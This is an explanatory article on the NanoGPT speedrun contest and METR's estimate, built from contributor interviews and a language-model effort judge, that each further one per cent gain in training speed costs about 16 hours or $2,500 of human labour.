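# Diminishing returns to human effort in neural network training, and the labour cost of each further percentage gain

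## What a one per cent gain in training speed means

Training a neural network is a long computation that adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs fit a body of data. How long this takes on given hardware depends on the training recipe: the network's architecture, the optimiser that makes the adjustments, the schedules, the data handling and the low-level code. Researchers improve recipes largely by trial and error. They find big savings quickly at first, often by copying a technique that already works elsewhere. Once a recipe is heavily tuned, most of the remaining gains are small, and researchers may spend days on failed ideas for each one that succeeds.

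The question is how much human labour a further one per cent of training speed requires, and whether that amount rises as the training recipe improves. The answer matters for forecasts of AI progress, because progress has depended heavily on better recipes as well as on more computing power and data, and because AI systems have begun to do some of the search for better recipes themselves. Much of the evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used the contest's history to estimate that each one per cent gain costs very roughly $2,500, or 16 hours of work.

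### Training runs and validation loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. At each training step, the model predicts a batch of text, the program compares the predictions with the actual next tokens, and the optimiser slightly changes the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) to make those tokens a little more probable.

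Validation loss measures how well the model predicts text that it has not trained on. For language models the standard measure is cross-entropy. Over N tokens of validation text it is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token | the tokens before it),

that is, the average natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token, with the sign reversed. Lower is better. A loss of 3.28, the speedrun's target, corresponds to a probability of e^−3.28, or about 1 in 27, for the token that really came next (a geometric mean over all the tokens).

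Loss falls fast at the start of a run and then more and more slowly. A longer run usually gives a lower loss, so a fair comparison of two recipes has to fix either the loss or the budget. The speedrun fixes the loss and records the time. *NanoGPT Slowrun*, a contest with the opposite design, fixes the training data at 100 million tokens, sets no limit on time or computation, and ranks entries by validation loss.

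### The rules of the NanoGPT speedrun

The speedrun started in May 2024 from a program by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that reproduces the smallest version (about 124 million parameters) of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. On a machine with eight Nvidia H100 data-centre GPUs, Karpathy's program took 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens to reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. Entrants have to reach that loss on the same hardware in less time.

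*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues, 2024), the repository that hosts the contest, sets three conditions. First, an entry must leave the streams of training and validation text unchanged, though it may divide them into batches and sequences of any size. Second, its mean validation loss must be at most 3.28, and because the loss varies from run to run, the entrant must supply enough runs to show this with p < 0.01. Changes that only make the same computation run faster are exempt from that test. Third, an entry may not use extra compiler settings, some of which save a few seconds of training but add half an hour of compilation. Otherwise "anything and everything is fair game", including the architecture, optimiser, learning rates, numerical precision and hand-written GPU code. An accepted entry that beats the previous best time is a record.

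The condition on data excludes real improvements. In January 2025 one contributor reached the target in 2.77 minutes, faster than the record at the time, using a tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) that nearly halved the vocabulary. Jordan and colleagues list the run as notable but outside the rules because it changed the tokens.

Contestants have more freedom to change the model than the contest's origin suggests. Records share a loss and a type of machine, but the models behind them can differ in almost everything else. A November 2024 copy of the rules, in Ecosyste.ms' catalogue entry *RWKV-7*, limits the model to 124 million active parameters per token, but the later list of rules has no such limit. *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026) describes a record of 6.7 seconds, down from 39.9, in which the machine's otherwise idle CPUs build a table of which tokens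 follow which phrases in the training text, and the model receives the most common continuations as hints. The contest also has a second track, which METR described in an earlier note, with a target loss of 2.92 and a starting model of 350 million parameters. METR's price is for the track with the smaller model.

The official time excludes compilation, which takes about seven minutes on a first run, and a warm-up on dummy data. When the organisers changed these arrangements after record 21, the time for an unchanged recipe rose from 2.933 to 2.997 minutes, about two per cent. Machines also differ slightly in speed, so each new official time is the previous one minus the measured saving, and it may not match any actual run. In an example that METR gives, the record stood at 86.10 seconds, but a contributor's machine took 86.74 seconds with the old code and 86.22 with the new. The maintainer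 checked the saving of 0.52 seconds and subtracted it from the official time, which made the new record 85.58 seconds.

### One per cent gains and log points

A one per cent gain cuts the current training time by one per cent. That meant 27 seconds when the record stood at 45 minutes, and 0.9 seconds when it stood at 90 seconds. Halving the time from 90 seconds to 45 lets the same machine train twice as many models in a day, just as halving it from 45 minutes to 22.5 does. As a share of the original 45 minutes, however, the 0.9-second cut is only 0.03 per cent, and the speedrun looks nearly finished at 90 seconds because contributors had already removed 96.7 per cent of it.

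One per cent gains multiply, so after n of them the training time is 0.99ⁿ of what it was. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition. If A is the speedup, the starting time divided by the current time, then total progress in log points is 100 × ln A. A one per cent cut in training time is 100 × ln(1/0.99), or about 1.005 log points. The percentage cut and the number of log points are nearly equal for small gains but differ greatly for large ones.

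METR's price rests on a stretch of the contest, from record 19 to record 82, in which training time fell by 57 per cent, from roughly 188.5 seconds to 81.2. That left 43 per cent of the time, so the speedup was 1/0.43, or 2.33, and 100 × ln 2.33 gives 84 log points. Counting the one per cent cuts directly leads to the same place: ln 0.43 divided by ln 0.99 is 84. Fifty-seven successive cuts of one per cent would have reduced the time by only 44 per cent. The choice of unit feeds straight into the price, since anyone who divides the hours worked by 57 instead of 84 arrives at a cost per one per cent that is 47 per cent too high. (Strictly, contributors earned about 87 log points, because the new timing rules and a re-run on newer software added almost five seconds to the clock after record 21. The discrepancy is small beside the uncertainty in the hours.)

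| Change in training time | Seconds saved | Share of the original 45 minutes | Cut in current time | Log points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 min to 44.55 min | 27 | 1.0% | 1% | 1 |
| 90 s to 89.1 s | 0.9 | 0.03% | 1% | 1 |
| 188.5 s to 81.2 s | 107.3 | 4.0% | 57% | 84 |
| 39.9 s to 6.7 s | 33.2 | 1.2% | 83% | 178 |

The last row is the record with the hints. Brunborg calls it a larger improvement than all earlier ones since the start of 2025 combined. That is correct in log points (178 against 168), but it saved less than a fifth as many seconds as those earlier records combined.

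Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, gave AI agents the code of one record and measured what fraction of the next record's saving, in seconds, the agents could recover. They then averaged this fraction over 19 such transitions. An agent gets the same credit for fully recovering the cut from 45 minutes to 31.4, worth 36 log points, as for fully recovering the cut from 2.992 minutes to 2.933, worth two. That is reasonable for testing whether agents can reproduce known work, but it would be a poor basis for calculating the labour cost of each percentage gain.

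### Average and marginal cost

The labour cost per one per cent is the time people spend, including on failed attempts, to gain a further one per cent. Multiplying it by a wage converts it to money. The average cost is all the labour so far divided by all the log points so far. The marginal cost is the labour needed for the next log point. Suppose the first 100 log points on some recipe took two hours each and the next 20 took ten hours each. The average is then 400 hours over 120 log points, or about 3.3 hours each, but a team deciding whether to continue should expect the next log point to take at least ten hours.

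METR wants to estimate the marginal figure, which it calls the local return, so it excludes the early part of the contest. Nobody can observe the labour cost of exactly one more gain, because successes arrive irregularly and vary in size. An estimate of marginal cost is therefore an average over a recent period that is long enough to smooth out luck but short enough that the cost changes little within it.

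Diminishing returns here means that each further log point takes more hours than the last. Records can shrink without this happening. If a two per cent record takes 32 hours and a later half per cent record takes eight, each one per cent still takes 16 hours. Returns can also diminish while records hold steady at one per cent each, if the hours behind them triple. Record sizes also depend on how much contributors choose to put into one entry. Up to the summer of 2026, before two exceptionally large records, the cuts in Brunborg's list run from 0.2 per cent, for a single gate in the attention mechanism, to 8.1 per cent, for an entry that combined a smaller attention layer with several changes to numerical precision and GPU code. A chart of record sizes therefore cannot settle whether returns to effort are falling unless it also gives the hours.

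### Turning a gain in loss into a gain in speed

Many ideas lower the final loss of a training run without changing its length. It is hard to tell whether a drop in loss of, say, 0.002 is large or small. To compare it with a gain in speed, one can calculate how much longer the old recipe would have to train to reach the same loss. If the old recipe reaches loss L in time T(L), and a new one reaches a lower loss L′ in that same time, the improvement is equivalent to a speedup of T(L′)/T(L). The same formula works with computation in place of time.

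*modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), an account by three Yale students of how they set a record, gives the figures needed to convert training time into loss. On their machine, the existing recipe ran for 1,440 scheduled steps, took 80.40 seconds and averaged a loss of 3.27941. Dropping 30 steps and changing nothing else saved 1.64 seconds, or two per cent, but raised the loss by 0.00375 to 3.28316, which misses the target. Close to the target, one per cent of training time is therefore equivalent to about 0.0018 of loss.

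The students then added a small correction to the model's attention mechanism, whose strength the model learns during training. It lowered the loss enough to make up for the 30 missing steps. The shortened run now averaged a loss of 3.27865 over ten runs, about four standard errors below 3.28, and so passed the significance test. But computing the correction took time, which cancelled two-thirds of the saving and left a net gain of 0.55 seconds, or 0.7 per cent. The same change would have counted as a two per cent gain if scored by steps, as in an experiment where the AI company Prime Intellect set agents to beat a mark of 3,500 steps.

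This exchange rate applies only near the loss and recipe at which it was measured. Loss curves flatten as training goes on, so the same 0.002 difference in loss is worth more time at a lower loss, and a rate from one recipe need not fit another. The middle of a training curve does not give the exchange rate either, because the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, falls on a schedule towards the end of the run. According to *modded nanoGPT WR*, the last 200 steps almost entirely determine whether a run meets the target. A proper conversion needs several complete runs with a shorter schedule. The loss of the unchanged recipe varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.0014, which at this rate is worth 0.8 per cent of training time, so a single run cannot distinguish a one per cent gain from luck.

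Some official records have this problem too. Jordan and colleagues later found that records 23 and 24, and probably 22 and 25, averaged a loss of 3.281, which is 0.001 above the target. They kept the records because the excess most likely came from an earlier change by the organiser. If the students' rate roughly held for the recipe of that time, the extra 0.001 was worth about half a per cent of training time, slightly more than the 0.4 per cent that records 23 and 24 each saved.

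A contest like the Slowrun needs a different measure because it deliberately does not count training time. The measure there is how much more data the old recipe would have needed to match the lower loss.

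## Where the gains in the NanoGPT speedrun came from

Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 people cut the speedrun's training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR counts 77 records in that period, including Karpathy's starting program. In April 2026 the count reached 82 and the speedup reached 33-fold. The latest published record, which Brunborg announced on 28 October 2026, is 6.702 seconds, about 400 times faster than the starting program. It is record 93 by METR's numbering.

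Contributors gained 266 log points by mid-January 2025, less than eight months after the start. The next 84 took them fifteen months.

| Record | Date | Time | Speedup | Log points since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 May 2024 | 45 min | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 June 2024 | 31.4 min | 1.4 | 36 |
| 3 | 4 October 2024 | 24.9 min | 1.8 | 59 |
| 12 | 19 November 2024 | 5.03 min | 8.9 | 219 |
| 19 | 13 January 2025 | 3.14 min | 14.3 | 266 |
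| 21 | 26 January 2025 | 2.93 min | 15.3 | 273 |
| 28 | 23 August 2025 | 2.81 min | 16.0 | 277 |
| 40 | 4 October 2025 | 2.36 min | 19.1 | 295 |
| 77 | March 2026 | 86.1 s | 31 | 345 |
| 82 | April 2026 | 81.2 s | 33 | 350 |
| 93 | 28 October 2026 | 6.7 s | 403 | 600 |

### How some of the changes work

Muon, an optimiser that Keller Jordan and Jeremy Bernstein introduced with record 3, is the contest's best-known product. Most of a language model's parameters sit in large matrices. At each training step the program computes a gradient for every matrix, which gives the direction in which to move the parameters to reduce the loss. These gradients are usually very strong in a few directions and weak in many others, so an ordinary update moves the matrix mainly along the strong ones. One can write any matrix G as USVᵀ, where U and V hold the directions and S holds their strengths, called singular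 values. Muon averages the recent gradients and replaces the result with approximately UVᵀ, which keeps all the directions but makes them about equally strong.

Computing U and V exactly at every step would take too long. Muon instead scales the matrix so that no singular value exceeds 1, and then applies one formula five times. Each application turns a singular value s into

3.4445s − 4.7750s³ + 2.0315s⁵.

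After five rounds, singular values of 1 and 0.01 have both become about 0.70. The procedure needs little more than matrix multiplication, which GPUs do very quickly. The resulting values range from about 0.7 to 1.1 instead of all being exactly 1, but according to *Modded-NanoGPT* this spread hardly affects training.

Record 3, which introduced Muon, cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, or 21 per cent. Muon's total contribution was larger, because a refinement a week later cut the time by another 10 per cent, and record 6, which spread Muon's extra computation over the eight GPUs, cut it by 14 per cent. Together, the three records reduced the time by 49 log points.

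Record 12 made a larger single cut of 30 per cent, from 7.2 minutes to 5.03. It changed attention, the part of the model in which each token draws information from earlier tokens. Previous versions split the text into sequences of 1,024 tokens, and each token could draw on all the earlier ones in its sequence. The new version used sequences of about 64,000 tokens and FlexAttention, a newly released feature of the PyTorch library. FlexAttention lets a programmer specify which earlier tokens each token can draw on, and turns that pattern into efficient GPU code. FlexAttention is sophisticated, but the contributor essentially just switched to it. Five days later, another contributor cut the time by a further 7 per cent by starting the run with a short attention window and widening it during training.

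Later gains are much smaller. Record 46, a batch-size schedule, cut the time from 134.9 to 132.2 seconds, or 2.0 per cent. The batch size is the number of tokens that the model processes before each update. Smaller batches allow more updates from the same text, but each update is noisier. Noise does less harm early in a run, when almost any sensible update lowers the loss, than near the end, so the schedule raises the batch size in three phases. Its contributor had read widely on the critical batch size, the point beyond which larger batches no longer speed up training enough to justify the extra tokens, and was writing a blog post about it.

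METR judges that Paired Head Attention, record 58, has no clear precedent in the literature. A model computes attention in several parallel heads, each with its own way of matching a token to earlier ones. The heads normally work separately, but record 58 joins neighbouring heads in pairs so that each can also search its partner's representation of the earlier tokens. The change cut the training time from 112.7 to 109.2 seconds, or 3.1 per cent. The contributor had spent part of the Christmas break trying about 30 ideas, most of which failed.

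The next record, 59, gained 2.1 per cent from a purely technical change. Each layer of the model multiplies its input by a matrix, sets the negative results to zero and squares the rest. If a GPU does these operations separately, it writes the intermediate results to memory and reads them back, and on modern hardware these transfers can take longer than the arithmetic. Record 59 combined the operations in a single hand-written GPU program, or kernel, which avoids most of the transfers. Record 27 had also saved time with a kernel. One of Muon's matrix products is symmetric, so the kernel computes half of the entries and copies them across the diagonal.

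Some ideas reached the main track from the second track, which uses a larger model. In a language model, each layer adds its output to a running total, and the last step turns that total into a prediction. The output of early layers therefore both supplies context to later layers and influences the prediction directly. *modded nanogpt backout* (2025) describes a way to separate these two effects, which led to a record on the second track. The model learns how much of the running total at layer 11 to subtract just before it predicts. Record 40 on the main track included a version of this method and cut the time from 146.8 to 141.5 seconds, or 3.6 per cent.

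### Imported, adapted and invented ideas

In April 2026, Manish Shetty of METR classified all 77 records with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Shetty went through the merged code change behind each record and labelled it on two scales, where the idea came from and how deep it was.

On the first scale, an imported idea is a technique taken directly from a paper or a library, such as FlexAttention. An adapted idea builds on existing work but changes it significantly. Record 11, for example, took a pattern of shortcut connections from the U-net, a network design, and fitted it to a language model. An invented idea originated in the speedrun. Imported ideas sped up training by a factor of 6.7, adapted ones by 3.0 and invented ones by 1.6. Together they multiply to a speedup of about 31, allowing for rounding. Because the factors multiply, they are best compared in log points,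 which are roughly 190, 110 and 47. By this measure, imported ideas account for more than half of the progress and invented ones for about a seventh.

The depth scale has four levels. Shallow changes include library upgrades and tuned settings, while moderate changes are adaptations that require expertise. Deep changes are novel ideas or non-obvious borrowings from another field, and a breakthrough is new research that others widely adopt. METR's example of a breakthrough is Muon, which the developers of the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used. Shallow and moderate changes together sped up training by a factor of about 21, and deeper changes added a further factor of about 1.5. Muon's first record accounts for more than half of that further gain in log points.

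Shallow changes could be very effective before the training recipe had been refined. Record 18 changed a single number, lowering the limit on the model's output scores from 30 to 15. This cut the training time by 4.8 per cent, more than Paired Head Attention did a year later. Among records 21 to 82, only record 62 made a larger cut, of 5.3 per cent, by giving the model a table of learned vectors for pairs of adjacent tokens.

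The labels are rough. Muon is labelled as invented, but *Modded-NanoGPT* traces many of Muon's details to an earlier contest in training image classifiers, and its central formula to a draft paper by Bernstein and Laker Newhouse. A stricter judge might have called it adapted, which would have moved about half of the log points out of the invented category. Many records also combine several changes under one label. Record 40, for example, saved 5.3 seconds. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, a contributor's post on the changes of mid-2025, roughly estimates that 2 seconds came from the subtraction step and 1.5 from padding a list of fewer than a hundred numbers to a length that the GPUs handle well. The tuning of various settings presumably accounts for the rest.

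The labels are rough, but they show a change around the beginning of 2025. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records. Most of the others brought Karpathy's reproduction of GPT-2 up to the standard of current research. Record 5, a typical example, combined four changes, including a different activation function and a normalisation step inside attention, and cut the time by 32 per cent, the largest cut of the contest's first two years. A third of the 57 records from 21 to 77 were inventions. The kind of work changed too. Early records mostly altered the model's architecture, those in the middle concentrated on attention and on dividing the work among GPUs, and later ones more often improved the optimiser and the kernels.

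METR's estimate of the labour cost of a one per cent gain uses only the records from 19 onwards, because METR judged that contributors had by then run out of easy ideas to import and that most later work was original. The April labels support this only in part. Inventions contributed about 47 log points, 23 of them from Muon's first record. That leaves about 24 for the inventions among records 21 to 77, out of a total of 76 for those records. Imported and adapted ideas therefore produced about two-thirds of the later progress. The later work was mostly original only if adaptations, which rest on other people's research, also count as original.

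### The lull of 2025

After record 21, on 26 January 2025, nobody set another record on the main track for four months. Three small ones followed in May, three more in July and one in late August. Because of the re-timing after record 21, the record time did not fall below its January level until 13 July. Over the seven months to the end of August, contributors gained about seven log points. The contest had produced a fifteenfold speedup in its first eight months, and some people who followed it concluded that it was now saturated.

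Twelve records followed in about a month, from 3 September to 4 October. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* covers the period from mid-July, during which training time fell by a fifth, from 178 seconds to about 140. It roughly estimates that changes to the model and how it learns saved 19 seconds, and that engineering saved nine. It lists 16 changes, and even the largest saved only an estimated four seconds each.

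Record 34 removed an inefficiency that remained in an already heavily tuned recipe. Its contributor had been studying how individual attention heads behave. Several heads in a language model commonly do nothing except attend to the previous token, and attention uses more computation than that task needs. The contributor added a small gate that mixes on average about 7 per cent of the previous token's representation directly into the current one. This saved 0.7 per cent of the training time.

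The lull therefore had more to do with which track people were working on than with a shortage of ideas. The record table in *Modded-NanoGPT* shows that the early contributors had moved to the second track. Between February and April 2025, while the main track stood still, they and one newcomer set six records on the second track and cut its time from 29.3 to 24.5 minutes, partly by using a compiler setting that the main track forbids. When the main track revived, the contributors to the first 21 records set only one of the next 20, a PyTorch upgrade, and new people set the rest. One of these new people, who did not work in AI and took part in their spare time, set nine of the sixteen records between mid-July and early October.

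A similar pause had occurred once before, between 6 June and 4 October 2024, when nobody set a record. In the next seven weeks, contributors cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 5.03. A period without records is therefore poor evidence that returns to labour have fallen, since few people may have been trying. It does not prove that returns have not fallen either, because the record table omits people who tried and failed.

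### The size of the gains and the number of people behind them

Records 2 to 19 cut the training time by a median of about nine per cent each, while the 63 records from 20 to 82 cut it by a median of just over one per cent. The decline began before record 20. After FlexAttention in November 2024, no record for well over a year cut the time by more than about 10 per cent.

The 15 largest of the 63 records in the later period accounted for slightly more than half of the total gain. They cut the time by 2.0 to 5.3 per cent each and together contributed 45 log points. Another 20 records cut it by between one and two per cent each and contributed 26 log points, and the remaining 28 cut it by less than one per cent each and contributed 16. METR noted in July 2026 that no contribution in this period exceeded 8 per cent. This matters for its estimate, because the labour cost of a one per cent gain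 would be hard to estimate if most of the progress came from one or two lucky finds.

Since then the pattern has broken. Records 83 to 91 mostly made gains of similar size to earlier ones and brought the time down to 67.6 seconds, although record 90 cut it by 8.1 per cent. Record 92 then cut the time by 40.9 per cent and record 93 by 83.2 per cent, more than any earlier record, including those of 2024. Record 92 combined at least six changes, including removing some of the model's layers, doing more of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, and computing the loss on only a sample of the vocabulary early in training. Combining many ordinary improvements in one record cannot fully explain such a large gain. Split evenly among the six components that Brunborg lists, the reduction is still almost nine log points per component, more than any whole record from 16 to 91.

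The two big records, 92 and 93, and record 62, the largest of the middle period, all move work from the network to a lookup table. Record 62 stored vectors for pairs of tokens, record 92 used a table of 84.6 million rows for short token sequences, and record 93 added Brunborg's table of hints. Those hints come from 37 billion tokens of text, about 50 times as many as the October 2025 recipe used for training. They help most with passages that appear only a few times in that text, such as quotations from *Moby-Dick*. On a handful of these, the loss is between 0.03 and 0.19, compared with 3.4 to 4.6 for a model without hints. Most of the overall gain, though, comes from ordinary phrases.

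The hints fit the contest's stated goal, which is any valid probability model that predicts the first 10.5 million validation tokens well enough. But part of the gain comes from using far more text, and it is debatable how much of that counts as a better way to train a network. The steady one per cent gains of 2025 came from refining one kind of recipe. Record 93 used a different kind and was several times faster, so the earlier small gains were not a sign that training times were approaching a floor.

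According to METR, the top ten of the 38 contributors up to record 82 produced 90 per cent of the speedup. METR finds this somewhat reassuring, because it makes a large pool of unobserved labour less likely. However, the figure mainly reflects the early months. The first 20 records account for 77 per cent of all log points up to record 82, and the table lists only ten people for those records, apart from the people behind the starting program. The two prolific contributors whom METR interviewed about their working hours had set 30 per cent of the records but produced only 12 per cent of the speedup, as one would expect of people who contributed mostly when gains were small. If METR counts these shares in log points, their 12 per cent is about 42 log points, or nearly half of the total gained between records 19 and 82.

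## Estimating the hours behind each gain

The public history of the NanoGPT speedrun gives the size, date and code of each record, but the contest never required contributors to log their hours. In July 2026, Cunningham, Shetty, Cheng and Rush estimated those hours for METR, which needed the cost of human labour to compare with the cost of AI agents. They asked two contributors how long six records had taken, had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from its code, and scaled up the model's estimates to match the contributors' answers. Other researchers could use the method on other optimisation problems, since it needs only a public history of improvements and a few contributors willing to say how long their work took.

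### Asking the contributors

The two contributors METR interviewed had set 25 of the 82 records. The interviewers asked each about their total time on the contest, their way of working and their equipment, then went through six records METR had picked to represent different types of optimisation. For each record, the contributor gave a best guess of the hours, usually described how they were split between reading, coding and experiments, and in most cases said how many had gone into failed approaches. METR published each guess with a range. The last column below divides the hours by the gain.

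| Record | Change | Gain | Hours (range) | Hours per 1% (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34 | Mixing the previous token into the current one | 0.7% | 25 (20–35) | 36 (29–50) |
| 38 | A more accurate formula inside Muon, from a paper | 0.3% | 16 (12–24) | 53 (40–80) |
| 43 | A one-line change, from a paper | 1.3% | 5 (3–8) | 4 (2–6) |
| 46 | Batch-size schedule | 2.0% | 40 (30–60) | 20 (15–30) |
| 53 | An old idea, reworked, with a three-phase schedule | 2.4% | 28 (20–40) | 12 (8–17) |
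| 58 | Paired Head Attention | 3.1% | 28 (20–40) | 9 (6–13) |
| All six | | 9.8% | 142 (105–207) | 14.5 (11–21) |

Record 38 took the most labour per one per cent gain and Record 43 the least, a difference of about fourteenfold, although both took their idea from an existing paper. Record 43 changed one line of code and worked after about two attempts. Record 38 took a couple of days of tuning, which brought no benefit until the contributor happened on a better learning rate, and even then it gained only 0.3 per cent. Much of the difference looks like luck. Nobody could have known beforehand which paper's idea would work so easily, so a sensible estimate of the labour per gain has to average over both kinds of outcome.

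Dividing total hours by total gain gives an average of 14.5 hours per one per cent. Averaging the six figures in the last column would instead give 22 hours, because it counts the 0.3 per cent gain from record 38 as heavily as the 3.1 per cent gain from record 58. The first method is the right one because someone who funds a long series of attempts pays for all the hours and receives the combined gain. Converting the gains to log points first makes little difference (142 hours over 9.9 log points is 14.3 hours each).

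The hours include much more than writing the final code. About 20 of the 25 hours for record 34 went into studying the validation text and the attention heads, and the contributor described most of that work as failed ideas. Writing the code took very little time, and tuning it took three to five hours. One of the two told METR that "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Both said they had not become faster with experience, because better tools and intuition only made up for the growing scarcity of ideas.

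The sample is only six records, but leaving out any one of them keeps the average between 13 and 17 hours. Errors in the contributors' memory matter more. The true figure could be as low as 11 hours if they overestimated every record as far as the ranges allow, or as high as 21 if they underestimated every record. All six records fall between numbers 34 and 58, which were set in the autumn and winter of 2025, and they account for only about 12 per cent of the log points gained between records 19 and 82. The two interviewees are also among the most successful people in the contest, so the average leaves out people who spent many hours and set no record.

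### Estimating effort from the code

For the records that nobody had asked about, METR used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as a judge, prompting it to rate each piece of work on a fixed scale. For each record, the model received the code change, the contributor's description, the public discussion, the timing logs and the size of the gain. The prompt also had a place for the labels METR had assigned in April for the depth and origin of each idea.

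The judge had to estimate how long a single experienced machine-learning engineer would take to develop the change from scratch, starting from the previous record's code. It split the answer into three parts. Research hours cover reading, understanding the code and finding the idea. Implementation hours cover writing the code and fitting it in. Experimentation hours cover tuning, debugging and failed attempts, but not the time that a machine spends on training. The prompt gave five reference points:

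- half an hour for changing a single setting
- four hours for a known and straightforward technique
- ten hours for implementing a method from a recent paper
- twenty hours for novel algorithms or complex engineering, such as custom GPU kernels
- thirty-five hours or more for a genuine invention

The work behind a finished change looks easier in hindsight than it was. The prompt therefore included a long warning to the judge that five lines of code might represent weeks of failed experiments, and an instruction to allow time for dead ends even if the description mentioned none.

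The Yale students' record illustrates the problem. According to *modded nanoGPT WR*, the submission changed about 15 lines, but the students had worked through a couple of dozen branches, separate copies of the code for separate ideas. About a third of the ideas failed on their first training run, and bugs in several others made it hard to tell whether the idea or the code was at fault. The first version of the idea that worked missed the target on every run. At METR's average rate, the students' gain of 0.7 per cent would have taken 11 hours, or less than half an hour per branch, and they almost certainly spent more.

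Over all records, the judge's estimates averaged 13 hours per record, with a standard deviation of eight, and came to about 10 hours per one per cent gain. METR checked the judge's consistency by running it once on the whole change and again on each intermediate version the contributor had saved, then adding up the results for the intermediate versions. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.88, and METR used their geometric mean. The correlation is evidence that the judge is consistent, but not that its estimates are right, since a judge that always missed the failed experiments would be just as consistent.

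The judge's prompt included the size of each gain, so METR also checked whether the judge had inferred the effort from it. Estimated hours and gains were uncorrelated, so it had not. The estimated hours also did not rise from earlier to later records, which is relevant to whether each further percentage gain takes more labour as a recipe improves.

The judge estimated that an imported change takes about two hours per one per cent gain, and an invented one about eight times as long. This result deserves less weight because the judge's prompt included the assumption that inventions probably require more exploration, so part of the difference came from the prompt. The comparison also seems to include the imports of 2024, which brought large gains because the recipe was still crude. The interviews do not show the same pattern. The three records that METR counts as clearly inspired by outside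 literature (38, 43 and 46) together took 17 hours per one per cent, compared with 13 for the other three.

The idea of estimating labour from code predates the language-model judge. *The standard coder* (2019) trained neural networks on the histories of open-source projects to predict how long a typical programmer would spend coding a given change. In one of its examples, the estimate is 0.123 standard hours, or about seven minutes. The method counts only coding time, not planning, so it would miss most of the work on the speedrun. A general language model can use the written discussion and include research time in its estimate, but the amount it includes is a guess.

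### Correcting the estimates with the interviews

For the six records from the interviews, the judge's estimates add up to about 90 hours and the contributors' estimates to 142. METR divided the contributors' total by the judge's and multiplied the judge's hours for the whole contest by the result, 1.58.

METR used a bootstrap to test how much this factor depends on the choice of records. It drew six records at random from the same six, allowing repeats, and recalculated the factor, doing this many times. The middle 95 per cent of the results ran from 1.07 to 2.62. This interval reflects the small number of records, but does not account for errors in the contributors' memory or the possibility that these two people differ from the rest.

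The judge and the contributors agreed only weakly on individual records. The largest gap was on record 46, the batch-size schedule. Its contributor submitted a small patch but reported 40 hours of work, much of it spent reading nearly every relevant paper and trying combinations of settings. The judge estimated about seven hours. This record accounts for 33 of the 52 hours that the judge missed. Without it, the correction factor would fall to about 1.2 and the final estimate to about 12 hours per one per cent.

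Tests on ordinary software work suggest that such errors are normal. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) compared a model's time estimates with tracked hours on 1,000 tasks from open-source projects. The correlation, measured on the logarithms of the hours, was 0.46 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.67 for the developers' advance estimates, so the model's estimates accounted for about a fifth of the variation and the developers' for a little under half. The developers had the advantage of knowing the code and having seen how long similar tasks took, whereas the model received only a title and a description. The model also overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones. If METR's judge does the same, its total may be roughly right even where its figures for single records are far off.

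A correction factor from one project does not carry over to another. METR's *exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (February 2026) used a different model to estimate how long METR staff's coding tasks would have taken without AI. On 34 tasks for which staff had also made estimates, the model was typically within a factor of two or three, but it was usually too high, whereas the speedrun judge was too low. The February prompt assigned no time to failed or abandoned work and called only for an estimate of how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful output. Staff who specialise in a task finish it faster than that. In the speedrun, failed work takes most of the hours and leaves few traces in the code. Anyone who repeats the method on a new problem therefore needs new interviews.

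METR's final figure of 16 hours per one per cent gain depends mainly on the interviews, even though they cover only six records. The judge's uncorrected estimates are 9.2 hours per one per cent on those six and about 10 hours on all records since number 19, so by its estimates the same gain took about nine per cent longer on the average later record. Raising the interview figure of 14.5 hours by nine per cent gives 15.8, which rounds to 16. Because the contributors' answers set the level and the judge adds only this small adjustment, the 16 hours do not independently confirm the interviews. The judge's uncorrected 10 hours come closer to an independent check, and they are about a third lower.

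The method of scaling up matters little. METR could have ignored the judge and assumed that each of the 63 records since number 19 took 23.7 hours, the average for the interviewed ones. Over 84 log points, that gives 17.8 hours per one per cent. More interviews would narrow the uncertainty far more than a better judge would. The upper end of the bootstrap interval is 2.4 times the lower end. Since such intervals shrink roughly with the square root of the sample size, using 24 records instead of six would reduce that ratio to about 1.6. Drawing the records at random and including people who set only one would also help.

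### From hours to a price

METR estimates that all the records from May 2024 to April 2026 took about 1,650 hours. Multiplying the 81 records after the starting program by 13 hours each and by the correction factor of 1.58 gives nearly the same total, 1,664 hours. That is less than one full-time working year, spread over 38 people and almost two years. At $150 an hour, the work is worth about $250,000.

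METR then plotted progress against cumulative spending and found a bend at about $50,000, around record 19. Before the bend, when contributors were mostly importing known techniques, they gained 266 log points for that $50,000, or roughly $190 each, which METR rounds to $200. After the bend, about $200,000 of labour bought 84 log points:

$200,000 / 84 ≈ $2,400 per one per cent, or 16 hours at $150.

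METR rounds this up to $2,500. Dividing by the 57 per cent cut in training time instead would give $3,500.

Uncertainty in the correction factor alone leaves a wide range around this price. At the factor's lower limit of 1.07, a one per cent gain takes 11 hours and costs $1,600. At its upper limit of 2.62, the same gain takes 26 hours and costs $3,900. To allow for still larger errors, METR repeats its comparison of the AI agents with people using human prices of $1,000 and $10,000, or about 7 and 67 hours at the same wage.

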